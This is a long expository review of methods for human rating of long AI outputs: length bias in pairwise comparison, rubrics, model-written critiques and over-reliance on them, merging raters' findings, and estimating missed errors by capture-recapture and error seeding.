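Excellent outputs were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. Someone who always picked the longer output would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons, far more often than the lawyers did. Yang and colleagues therefore took 300 pairs, had the model rewrite the lower-quality output to be longer than the excellent one, and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge the pairs again. The share of these pairs in which the lawyers preferred the excellent output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

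A simple model separates the effect of length (L) from everything else (Q):

- Before the change: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%
- After the change: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 2L = 26.6 points, so L is 13.3 and Q is 7.0. Length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. If the outputs were of equal length, we would expect the lawyers to choose the excellent one 57% of the time.

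This isn't necessarily a bias, since a longer memo may be better because it covers more exceptions. The rewritten outputs may also have become more useful as they got longer. But 57% is only slightly above the 54.2% for rubrics. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because they cover different judgments and nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. Even so, much of the advantage of pairwise comparison could disappear when outputs are equally long.

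The speed of the comparisons is further evidence of this. Judging by the reported differences in length, the three outputs for a typical task probably totaled about 4,000 words, which would take more than 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Three comparisons at the median speed take less than six minutes, so many lawyers must have skimmed, and length is easy to see when skimming. Comparisons matched the intended order 70.8% of the time in the slower half of the evaluations and 64.9% of the time in the faster half. Rubric scores were about equally accurate in both halves.

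The intended order may also not have been the right one. Lawyers with up to seven years of experience agreed with it about 74% of the time, but those with at least 20 years did so only 56% of the time. The most experienced group had only seven lawyers. They may have been less careful or may have disagreed with the prompts' description of excellent work.

All six qualities also rose and fell together in the outputs, whereas a real memo may be thorough but badly reasoned. Different rubrics might also have done better. Scores from the litigation rubrics had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with the intended order, compared with −0.09 for the business transaction rubrics. A general weakness in rubric scoring would not obviously explain this difference, though with 14 and 16 tasks it could partly be chance.

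RubricBench reports more favourable results for rubrics. People who compared pairs of responses using expert-written criteria were right 92% of the time, even though the worse response was often the longer one. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but good criteria may well keep raters from favouring a response because it is long.

### Using both methods together

An organiser who has to decide whether a report can go out, or what to correct first, needs a rubric, because a comparison only shows which report is better. Yang and colleagues also defend rubrics, arguing that rubrics can show why one output is better than another.

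Pairwise comparison is better suited to choosing between two models or two prompts, when the organiser can collect many judgments and doesn't need to know what is wrong with each output. The outputs should be of similar length where possible. For long reports, the time advantage in JudgmentBench largely disappears, because two 9,000-word reports take four hours to read at NASA's rate and pairwise comparison saves only three minutes on the judgment.

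Yang and colleagues suggest using a rubric to guide a comparison, which is essentially what people did in RubricBench. A rater could score two reports on the eight criteria, then say which one they would rather rely on and why. If the choice contradicts the scores, the organiser should read both reports, because the rubric may omit something important or the rater may have liked the longer report for no good reason. Nobody seems to have tested this procedure on reports of 9,000 words.

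Before using a new rubric widely, an organiser can check it on a small set of outputs whose faults are known. Two raters score the outputs independently, and the organiser measures their agreement on each criterion separately, because overall agreement can be high even when nobody understands one of the criteria. The organiser can also remove the charger costs from a sound report and have it scored again, since the weights are wrong if the score barely falls.

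Even a good rubric leaves out some faults. NASA expects inspectors to think beyond their checklist, but raters can easily ignore an instruction to do so, or a question such as "Did you notice any other problems?" It is harder to ignore an open question that needs a specific answer, such as "Which passage that no criterion covers would you least like to rely on, and why?" Raters should answer it after reading the report and before scoring, while they still remember more than the eight points on the list. Some will name a passage that turns out to be fine, and the organiser will spend a few minutes checking it.

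The answers also show when to revise the rubric. If raters of the bus reports keep objecting that nobody has considered drivers' training, training should become a criterion. To keep the rubric at eight criteria, the organiser has to remove or merge another, preferably one that has caught nothing serious and doesn't guard against a disaster. Scores from before and after the change are not comparable, so someone should rescore a few old reports with the new rubric before announcing that the model has improved.

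## Giving raters model-written critiques

A rubric lists what raters should check, but they still have to find the faults. A second model can help by reading the output and writing a critique that points out possible errors for them to check. For example, a critique might note that the report on electric buses gives the battery life as both eight and twelve years, the kind of contradiction raters easily miss. But raters may believe a critique that is wrong, or check only the passages it mentions and skim the rest.

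### Who writes the critique and what the rater sees

The critic can be the model that wrote the output, a different model or a person. The original model is the most convenient choice but probably the worst. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that models are more lenient towards their own outputs. A model that got a fact wrong while writing may also well get it wrong again while checking.

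Whoever writes a critique should not also decide what to do about it. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, argue that an academic reviewer who criticises a paper shouldn't be able to reject it single-handedly on the basis of that criticism. They support this with an argument rather than an experiment, but the principle also suits model-written critiques, where the model should list possible faults and the rater should decide which ones are real.

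The organiser also has to decide when the rater sees the critique. In an inspection, people prepare alone and hand in their logs before they hear what their colleagues found. A rater who opens the report and the critique together works faster, but no longer gives an independent opinion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to make an initial decision before seeing it. But a critique saves no reading time if the rater has already spent two hours reading the report at NASA's rate.

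Finally, a critique can contain several kinds of information, and the organiser can hide some of them.

| Part of the critique | Example for the bus report |
|---|---|
| Search results | Links to ten pages about bus batteries, with short excerpts |
| Evidence | A sentence from a manufacturer's warranty that covers eight years |
| Reasoning | The warranty ends after eight years, so the figure of twelve has no support |
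| Verdict | Inaccurate |
| Confidence | 65% |

Showing raters only the critique's evidence leaves them to work out whether the report is wrong, without a verdict they might be tempted to simply accept.

### From summaries to code

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained a language model to write critiques of summaries. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI then applied the idea to code. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into Python code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug. Contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these ratings to train a critic called CriticGPT.

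CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors caught fewer bugs mainly because they made fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular software libraries well enough and some bugs were difficult.

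The researchers also tested people and the critic as a team. Contractors received a form already filled in with the critic's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. These teams covered serious bugs much more completely than people alone and about as completely as the critic alone. They reported fewer imaginary or trivial bugs than the critic, but more than people working without it.

The contractors mostly filtered the critic's comments, deleting comments more often than they added them. The team's reviews were no more complete than the critic's own. There may have been little left to find, or the contractors may have stopped searching once they had a plausible list. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

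A longer critique catches more bugs but raises more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance, and the standard version of CriticGPT commented on four passages on average. They don't know which balance is best for raters. For a long report, the best balance depends on how much time a rater spends on each false alarm, since ten false alarms at six minutes each would take an hour.

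CriticGPT also reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, contractors looked at the answer again with the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This suggests critiques uncover errors that raters miss. However, the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and some contractors may have accepted criticisms that were wrong.

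The code in these tests was short and confined to a single file. McAleese and colleagues didn't study bugs spread across many lines, which are the closest equivalent to a contradiction between two distant pages.

### Google DeepMind's experiments on 1,918 sentences

Later experiments examined more closely how people use a model's advice. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind took 1,918 sentences from answers that the company's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

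The researchers then trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check facts. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded any runs that didn't follow the required format, and took the most common verdict from the rest. The confidence score was the share of these valid runs that gave that verdict. If 31 of 50 valid runs rated a sentence accurate, the confidence was 62%.

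This score was a good guide to where the model needed help. The researchers kept the model's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used people's judgments for the other 280 sentences. On those sentences, the model was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of online raters was right 71.3% of the time.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| Individual raters | 75.1% |
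| Model | 87.7% |
| Model, with people voting on the 280 least certain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the model's evidence | 91.3% |

The 62% threshold was among those that worked best on these same sentences, so dividing the work might help a little less on new ones. These figures also imply that the model made about 125 mistakes on the 1,638 sentences where the best arrangement used its verdict and no human judgments. Those mistakes are about three quarters of the errors left in that arrangement.

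Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance to find out what raters should see, using a separate group of about 70 people for each. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 difficult sentences. Its middle columns split these sentences by whether the model's verdict was right, even for groups that did not see the verdict.

| What raters saw | Model right | Model wrong | All 280 sentences |
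|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. Showing raters everything except the confidence score made them much more accurate when the model was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. This over-reliance cancelled most of the benefit. Showing evidence without a verdict helped when the model was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. It was also the only form of assistance that significantly raised overall accuracy.

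Over-reliance was statistically significant when raters saw a verdict with either the reasoning or a confidence score. A wrong verdict by itself also seemed to lower accuracy, but the difference could have been due to chance. Search results without selected quotations made almost no difference (68.7%). Showing raters two model-written cases, one for and one against the sentence, didn't help either (64.9%), perhaps because there was so much to read.

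Warning raters that the assistant made mistakes, both in training and in a label above its findings, didn't solve the problem. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues offered to double raters' hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. When the model was wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unassisted raters. All forms of assistance also made raters slower.

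### How much of the gain lasted

The 91.3% came from an extra round open to people who had taken part before. The researchers compared it with unassisted votes from the first round, when raters had less experience with the task. Practice may therefore explain part of the two-point improvement.

A third round gives a fairer comparison because it tested people with and without assistance at the same time. By then, unassisted raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. When people voted on the model's least certain cases, combined accuracy was 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with evidence. Individual raters who saw all the assistance, including the confidence score, did worse on the difficult sentences than those who had none (70.0% against 74.1%).

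An organiser who tests a critic on newcomers may therefore overestimate how much it will help them six months later. A sensible check is to keep withholding the critique from a random share of the work and comparing the results with the rest. Adding raters may be a better use of resources than adding a critic. In the round that produced the 91.3%, individuals who saw evidence were right 75.1% of the time on the difficult sentences, while a majority vote of several such people was right 84.5% of the time.

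These experiments all tested judgments of single sentences. Raters could see the rest of the chatbot's answer, but the software showed them which sentence to judge. A 9,000-word report has several hundred sentences, and a rater with a critique has to decide which of them deserve attention. The experiments show how people respond to a wrong verdict on a passage they are already examining, but not whether they still examine passages that the critique doesn't mention.

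### Reviewing court filings with an assistant

Showing raters the verdict worked well in a test on longer documents. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles on lawsuits over unpaid debts (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*). If the person sued doesn't respond, the court can rule for the company that bought the debt, but court staff should first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. They have about four minutes per case, and case files average 55 pages.

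The researchers built an assistant that checks seven requirements, such as whether the company sued within the legal time limit. For each one, it gives a verdict and an explanation, with quotations linked to their source pages. Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the assistant, in up to ten minutes per case.

Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate (5.3 percentage points) and took 25.9% less time per requirement. The biggest improvements were on requirements that involved searching many pages for a particular fact. For the balance of the debt, accuracy rose from 86% to 95%.

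Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. When students rejected a case over the date of the last payment, those without the assistant were right 41% of the time and those with it 57%. The results for missed defects are less certain because there were few defects to find. Students with the assistant caught 94% of the 18 cases in which the company had asked for more than its original claim allowed, and the others caught 61%. Students with the assistant caught slightly fewer faulty addresses (63% against 68%), but the difference was one case.

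Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that people without it would have avoided. Worledge and colleagues found that the benefit of the assistant's correct advice outweighed the harm from the mistakes students accepted.

Why did verdicts help here and not at DeepMind? One likely reason is that the assistant was right much more often, between 87% and 98% of the time depending on the requirement. The effect of advice on a rater's accuracy depends on how often the advice is right, which we can call p:

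Change in accuracy = p × (gain when the advice is right) − (1 − p) × (loss when it is wrong)

In the DeepMind experiment, evidence with reasoning and a verdict gained 14.7 points when the model was right and lost about 16.5 when it was wrong. Evidence alone gained 8.0 and 2.5 points. If these effects stayed the same at other levels of p, the result would be:

| How often the model is right | Evidence only | Evidence, reasoning and verdict |
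|---|---|---|
| 60.5% | +5.8 points | +2.4 points |
| 74% | +6.6 points | +6.6 points |
| 90% | +7.5 points | +11.6 points |

The effects would change somewhat, because people do better on easy sentences without help and so have less to gain. But the pattern agrees with Jain and colleagues' results, in which some of the fuller forms of assistance did better than evidence alone where the model was more confident. Organisers should therefore measure how often their critic is right on their own kind of document before they show raters its verdicts. If it is wrong on a third of its points, evidence alone is the better choice.

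This average weights all mistakes equally. If one missed error could ruin a project, an organiser might still prefer to hide the verdicts of a critic that is right 90% of the time, because raters who haven't seen the verdicts are more likely to catch the critic's mistakes.

The court study has two other limits as evidence about reviewing AI outputs. The students reviewed filings from debt collectors, not text written by a model. Unlike a rater with a free-form critique of a research report, they also had to decide on each of the seven requirements separately, so they couldn't ignore one just because the assistant had found nothing wrong.

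Worledge and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% with no measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. For long texts, directing raters to the right passage may be more useful than describing what is in it.

### Critiques of agent traces and research papers

For *Counsel*, Pisupati and colleagues had language models review each step taken by customer-service and coding agents, flag any errors and explain them. Three data scientists then read the traces and judged the flags. They could call a flag correct, say that it marked the right step but explained the error badly, or reject it.

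Judging all the flags in a trace took about 20 minutes for customer-service traces and 30 for coding traces. The three agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 on the 15 traces they all judged (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The students in LongRCA Bench, who had to find the decisive error themselves, chose the same step only 40% of the time. The traces and the measures of agreement differ, but people probably agree much more easily on whether a given step is wrong than on where a run went wrong.

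The best critic marked the right step in about 88% of its flags, but it also gave a sound explanation in only about 65%. So in roughly a quarter of its flags, it found the right step but misexplained the error. A developer who trusts the explanation could fix the wrong thing. Raters could see the flagged step first and write down their own explanation before they open the critic's.

The data scientists read only traces in which a critic had flagged at least one step, and they judged only the flagged steps. Pisupati and colleagues explain that this kept the work manageable, but it means that the dataset measures false alarms and not missed errors. A critic could score well on it by flagging only the most obvious mistakes.

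The largest trial of model-written critiques was at AAAI-26, an academic AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers in the main review received one AI review in addition to at least two human ones. The AI reviews were clearly labelled and contained no scores or recommendations. They cost less than a dollar each, and the system wrote all of them within a day.

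In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, they rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones at identifying technical errors. They also thought AI reviews overemphasized minor issues more than human ones did (by 0.38 points) and contained more technical errors of their own (by 0.22).

These are opinions from people who chose to answer, and nobody counted the errors that each kind of review found. Authors gave more than half of the responses and were more favourable to the AI reviews than committee members were. Among committee members who answered about an AI review, 47% agreed that it raised concerns a human would have had difficulty catching. But 49% said it overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and only 14% disagreed. Raters who look no further than a critique would miss those points.

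Only 14% of committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. Over-reliance doesn't seem to have been common, though people may not notice or admit that a review has influenced them. Some respondents complained that the reviews were too long and didn't separate serious problems from small ones. An organiser could ask the critic to list the most damaging problem first and stop after ten problems, for the same reason that inspectors limit their checklists.

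### Why people leave wrong suggestions uncorrected

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied how 2,784 people corrected suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Participants checked a suggested figure for greenhouse gas emissions against each of ten tables from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control which were wrong. They based the results on the last seven tables, where four of the suggestions were wrong.

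Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This extra work made them accept more suggestions, both correct and incorrect, and their overall accuracy was no lower than that of the other half (68% against 66%).

For raters who are supposed to find errors, this is a bad trade even if accuracy stays the same, because a missed error usually does more harm than an unnecessary check. An organiser could remove the incentive to accept a suggestion by requiring the same work for either answer, for example by having raters copy the figure from the table before they accept or reject it. Beck and colleagues didn't test this.

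Correction rates also depended heavily on the kind of error. Participants corrected 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. Laypeople reading critiques could easily show the same pattern, noticing a misquoted number but missing a misapplied accounting rule.

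People who were more sceptical of AI did better, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Beck and colleagues had measured these attitudes a week earlier, but for fewer than half of the participants. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, so a few obvious mistakes at the start are unlikely to keep raters alert.

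The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better alone.

### Grading first and seeing the model's grade later

With staged unblinding, raters record their own judgment before they see the automatic one. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) used this method to check automatic grading of model answers to business school cases. Three people experienced in grading such work first confirmed that the question and the reference answer were usable. They then wrote their own rubric and graded the model's answer with it. After that, they saw the automatic rubric and grade, assessed them, and compared them with their own.

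On the ten answers that all three people graded, their scores had only a moderate rank correlation (0.54) with the automatic ones. Yet they considered 96% of the automatic scores acceptable or mostly acceptable, and in 74% of cases they thought the automatic score was at least as good as their own.

These results can both hold because two reasonable graders can give different scores to an essay about business strategy. But seeing a score may also make it more convincing. If Patel and colleagues had only asked whether the automatic scores looked acceptable, they would have found almost complete approval and missed the differences. They used staged unblinding to validate automatic grades and didn't test whether it makes raters more accurate.

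The method is close to what inspectors do when they hand in their logs before the meeting. For the bus report, it could work like this:

1. The rater reads the report, carries out any assigned task and logs every defect.
2. The rater submits the log, and the software locks it.
3. The software shows the passages that the critic questioned, with evidence but no verdicts.
4. The rater decides whether each passage contains an error and records what settled the question.
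5. The software shows the critic's reasoning and verdicts. If the rater has a change of mind, they add a new entry with a reason and leave the old one in place.

With two hours of reading and ten questioned passages at six minutes each, this takes about three hours. Showing the critique at the start would save time if it let the rater skip some of the reading, but skipping that reading would also cause the harm. An organiser who doesn't have three hours for every report could use the full procedure on a sample. The locked logs would show which errors raters find without help and which they find only with the critique.

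### Errors that the critique doesn't mention

None of these experiments measured whether a critique makes people miss the errors it doesn't mention in a long text. Suppose a report contains ten errors and the critique mentions six of them. A rater without the critique has a 40% chance of finding each error. A rater with the critique confirms 90% of the errors it mentions, so the total number they find depends on how carefully they read the rest of the report.

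| Procedure | Mentioned errors found (of 6) | Other errors found (of 4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 2.4 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Critique first, rest read as carefully as usual | 5.4 | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| Critique first, rest read half as effectively | 5.4 | 0.8 | 6.2 |
| Critique first, rest not read | 5.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Report first, critique afterwards | 5.6 | 1.6 | 7.2 |

Even a rater who reads only the passages the critique questions finds more errors than a rater with no critique. With a critic this good, the number of errors found is a weak argument against critiques. If the critique mentioned only three of the ten errors, the same rater would find 2.7, fewer than the 4.0 found without a critique.

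The more serious problem is that a critic will tend to miss the same kinds of error in every report, whereas people who read without help miss different things on different days. If the critic never flags omitted costs, and raters stop looking for them, those omissions will get through every time. McAleese and colleagues warn that consistent new biases of this kind could make ratings less useful for training models.

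Agreement between raters won't reveal the problem either. Beck and colleagues point out that people who have seen the same suggestions may agree because the suggestions influenced all of them. Three raters who see the same critique are less independent than three who see none, so the third adds less than the usual calculation suggests.

A direct test would use long reports with planted errors. For each rater, the researchers would choose at random which errors the critique mentions, because otherwise the unmentioned errors might be the harder ones. Some raters would get no critique, some would get it at the start, and others would get it after handing in their own log. All would have the same total time. The main result would be how many of the unmentioned errors each group found. If raters who saw the critique first found clearly fewer than those who got none, organisers would have good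 reason to show it later.

The same experiment could test whether each perspective role should have its own critique. The source checker for the bus report might receive quotations from the cited documents, and the engineer an independent estimate of the range in winter. Each rater would have fewer points to check, all relevant to their task. The AAAI-26 system worked somewhat like this, with separate stages for a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. In a test on published papers with deliberately introduced faults, it found more of them than a model given a single general request. But the system also had web search, a tool for running code and a stage in which it criticised its own draft, so the separate stages may not explain the improvement. The test also didn't measure how many faults people found with the system's help.

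Separate critiques could also make the raters less likely to miss the same problems, since the engineer wouldn't see the critique given to the source checker. This would work less well if one model wrote all the critiques, because it might overlook the same things in each. Some roles may be better off without a critique. The fleet manager is supposed to find gaps by drafting a purchasing plan, and someone given a list of problems could easily check those instead.

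## Merging findings and measuring what raters missed

The raters' logs give the organiser several lists of defects that partly repeat and partly contradict one another. Someone has to merge them into one list of corrections. The organiser will also want to know how many errors no rater found, but the logs alone are weak evidence of that.

### From several lists to one

The first step is to match duplicate entries. Checking whether a single correction would settle both entries is a better test than comparing their locations. If the bus report gives two different battery lives, the source checker might log one figure and the engineer the other, although both entries describe the same contradiction. Two raters can also highlight the same sentence for different reasons, one because the figure is wrong and the other because the citation leads nowhere. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two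 groups of people marked errors in the same summaries. On the longer ones, their marks overlapped with an F1 score of 0.20 by a strict count and 0.34 by a looser one, where 1 would mean identical marks.

The next problem is false reports, which can be numerous. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) rechecked 108 of the passages that human annotators had marked and judged only 45% of the marks fully correct. If the organiser passes false reports on, someone will change text that was right.

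Inspection teams filter out false reports when they meet. *Assessing defect detection performance of interacting teams in object-oriented design inspection* (2004) describes an experiment with 54 students, comparing teams that held a meeting against pooled lists from people who didn't. The teams found few new defects in their meetings, and the pooled lists were more complete, but the teams that met reported fewer false defects. An organiser can probably get the same benefit with less effort by asking one person who rated nothing to check every entry.

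This adjudicator should look at the evidence instead of counting votes. Peng and colleagues settled disagreements over rubric criteria by going back to the output. For a research report, that means opening the source or redoing the calculation, and recording what decided the matter. Hiding how many raters logged each defect also helps, since the adjudicator might otherwise dismiss one that only one rater noticed. At six minutes an entry, a list of 16 takes about an hour and a half.

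Some disagreements remain after every check. The fleet manager might call a missing delivery schedule a major defect, while the engineer thinks it belongs in another document. Both know the schedule is missing, so no source will settle the dispute. The organiser should keep both views, with reasons, and let whoever commissioned the report decide. But if further evidence could change one rater's mind, the dispute is factual, and recording it as a difference of opinion would leave an error in the report.

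### Why agreement is not enough

Two raters can agree perfectly on a text and both miss its errors. Suppose a report has 300 sentences, ten of which contain an error, and two pairs of raters mark the sentences they think are wrong.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Errors each rater marks | 2 | 6 |
| Errors both raters mark | 2 | 3 |
| Sentences on which they agree | 100% | 98% |
| Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) | 1.00 | 0.49 |
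| Errors the pair finds together | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

An organiser who selected raters by their agreement would keep the first pair and retrain the second. Agreement is still useful for finding unclear instructions, but it can't replace a count of errors found.

Using experts as the standard doesn't remove the problem. In the test by Chen and colleagues, an automatic judge could lose marks for noticing an error the experts had overlooked. Pooling findings has a similar weakness. In *LLM Code Reviews*, a case study of models that review code, each model's score is roughly its share of the defects that the models found collectively. The true share can only be lower, because the score leaves out defects that every model missed.

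### Estimating missed errors from the overlap

The overlap between two lists does contain some information about missed errors. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, sets out an argument by the mathematician George Pólya. Suppose a text has e errors and two proofreaders have probabilities p and q of finding each one. The first finds about a = pe errors and the second about b = qe. If they work independently, both find about c = pqe of the same errors. When we multiply a by b and divide by c, the unknown probabilities cancel out:

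e ≈ ab ÷ c

Biologists use the same formula to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. The method is called capture-recapture. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues explain how inspectors can use it to decide whether a document needs a second inspection.

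If one rater finds 12 errors and another finds 10, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20. Together they have found 16, so they have missed about 4. If they have only 2 errors in common, the estimate is 60. They have then found 20 and missed about 40.

The formula breaks down at the extremes. As *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) points out, two lists with nothing in common give an infinite estimate, and two identical lists imply that nobody missed anything. A common correction, due to Chapman, adds one to each count:

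e ≈ (a + 1)(b + 1) ÷ (c + 1) − 1

This gives 19 for the first example, 47 for the second, and 142 if the lists of 12 and 10 don't overlap. But if two raters find the same ten errors, the estimate is still ten, even if they both missed the same five others.

Estimates from one report are also very imprecise. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), which uses the method to count markets that two automatic searches had flagged, gives the variance of Chapman's estimate:

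Variance = (a + 1)(b + 1)(a − c)(b − c) ÷ [(c + 1)²(c + 2)]

For our two raters with 6 errors in common, the 95% interval for the total number of errors is 14 to 25. Since they found 16, they may have missed between none and nine. If they had only 2 in common, they may have missed between none and about 60.

Klazar proved that Pólya's formula works for independent readers if the text has enough errors, but the guarantee is extremely conservative. For two readers who find 60% and 50% of the errors, it ensures an estimate within 20% of the true total nine times out of ten only if the text has about 22,000 errors. The variance formula suggests that about 45 would be enough, which is still more than most model reports are likely to contain.

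Mistakes in merging the lists carry over into the estimate. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) addresses this problem for records matched across two files, where wrong links and missed links both distort the overlap. In our first example, overlooking two of the six matches raises the estimate from 20 to 30, and wrongly matching two further pairs lowers it to 15. False reports that appear on only one list inflate the estimate. If each list has two of them, removing them lowers the estimate from 20 to 13. The organiser should therefore finish the adjudication before calculating the estimate.

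### Hard errors and separate roles

Pólya's argument assumes every error is equally easy to find. Briand and colleagues tested several versions of capture-recapture on requirements documents with known defects, which NASA developers had read in their usual way. The estimates tended to be too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough. For larger teams, they recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

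Separate roles distort the estimate in the opposite direction. The table shows the expected results for two raters of a report with 20 errors, using the detection probabilities from the earlier team examples. In the second row, half the errors are easy to detect (0.7) and half are hard (0.1). In the third, each rater's role covers half the errors (0.7 inside the role, 0.2 outside it).

| Two raters | Each finds | Both find | Estimated missed | Actually missed |
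|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists, errors equally hard | 8 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Generalists, half the errors hard | 8 | 5 | 1.8 | 9 |
| Specialists in different roles | 9 | 2.8 | 13.7 | 4.8 |

The specialists miss the fewest errors, but the estimate of missed errors is highest for them. An organiser who trusted it would reinspect the report that was read best and release the one that was read worst.

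This is a realistic concern, because *PBR vs. checklist* (2006) found less overlap in teams using perspective-based reading than in those using a checklist. The students at Lund showed no clear difference between roles, so the effect may sometimes be small, but it is likely to be large when roles come with different tasks. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) describes a similar problem with crowdsourced databases, where one worker who adds many entries at once can push the estimated total too high. A source checker who opens 30 citations that nobody else opens could have the same effect.

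To fix this, the organiser can have both raters read the same passage with the same general instructions before they start on their roles, and apply the formula only to what they log there. A 1,500-word passage would contain only about three of the 20 errors in a 9,000-word report, so the organiser should add up the counts from many reports before applying the formula. The result describes how well raters do on average, not how many errors remain in a particular report.

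Alternatively, both raters can first read the whole report at an ordinary pace, which takes each 38 minutes. This gives more errors to count, but a quick reading mostly catches the easy ones, so the estimate will tend to be too low. Either way, raters should hand in these logs before they see a critique. If a critique points both of them to the same six errors, the overlap will be large however carelessly they read the rest.

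### Checking what raters accepted

Nobody seems to have used capture-recapture to estimate how many errors raters missed in a model's output. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) comes closest. It estimates how many useful pieces of a prompt a search has not yet found, based on how many it found exactly once and how many exactly twice. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) puts an upper limit on the chance that the next test session will reveal a new kind of failure. That limit could help an organiser judge whether a list of known faults is nearly complete, but it wouldn't reveal faults that raters fail to recognise.

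A more direct method is to have an expert recheck some of the text that raters accepted. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an automatic checker for answers about heart disease. Experts first audited the questions it had flagged. This left errors elsewhere uncounted, so they also examined claims it had accepted.

The expert will usually want to recheck a larger share of the doubtful claims, so the estimate of missed errors has to account for that. Suppose raters accept 300 claims, 20 of which a second model disputes. The expert rechecks all 20 and finds 8 errors, then rechecks a random 20 of the other 280 and finds 1. The best estimate is 8 + 280 × 1/20, or 22 missed errors. Pooling the two samples would give 9 errors in 40 claims, or an estimate of 68 errors in all 300. In the heart-disease study, simple pooling would also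 have overstated the miss rate about threefold.

Finding one error in 20 claims gives only a shaky estimate of the error rate. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) recommends inspecting at least 500 items, or all of them if there are fewer. It also reports that only 18% of the surveyed publications that used human annotation gave an error rate. For long reports, an expert could recheck ten randomly chosen claims in each of 50 reports.

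### Planting errors

Seeding a report with a known number of errors lets the organiser estimate how many real errors raters missed. Briand and colleagues trace the idea to Mills, who planted defects in software before testing it. If raters find 6 of 10 planted errors, their detection rate is 60%. If they also find 9 real errors, the report probably had 15 (9 ÷ 0.6), and they missed 6.

This works only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Briand's report describes an objection from Musa and colleagues, who thought that planted defects were much easier to find. If raters found only 45% of the real errors, the report they reviewed had 20 and they missed 11.

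Known cases can also correct for false alarms. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an annotator who checked the labels on images also judged some whose correct label was known. The annotator overlooked 29% of the wrong labels and never rejected a right one. The true share of wrong labels is then:

True share = (observed share − false alarm rate) ÷ (1 − false alarm rate − miss rate)

If that annotator rejected 10% of a new set of labels, the formula would put the true figure at 14%.

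The best source of realistic errors to plant is the list of faults that raters have confirmed in earlier reports. An organiser can turn a trial of 12 buses into one of 120, delete "up to" before a range, or remove the cost of chargers. Changing one figure may require changes elsewhere, so that the rater doesn't notice a contradiction instead of the intended error. A second person should confirm that each planted error is an error and that a rater could detect it with the material provided.

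Models can do some of the work of planting errors. For *FLAWS* (2025), which tests whether models can find errors in scientific papers, models inserted the errors and a series of filters removed those that were invalid or too easy. The filters removed a larger share of some error types than others, which changed the mix. An organiser who filters planted errors should compare the final mix with the faults that models actually produce.

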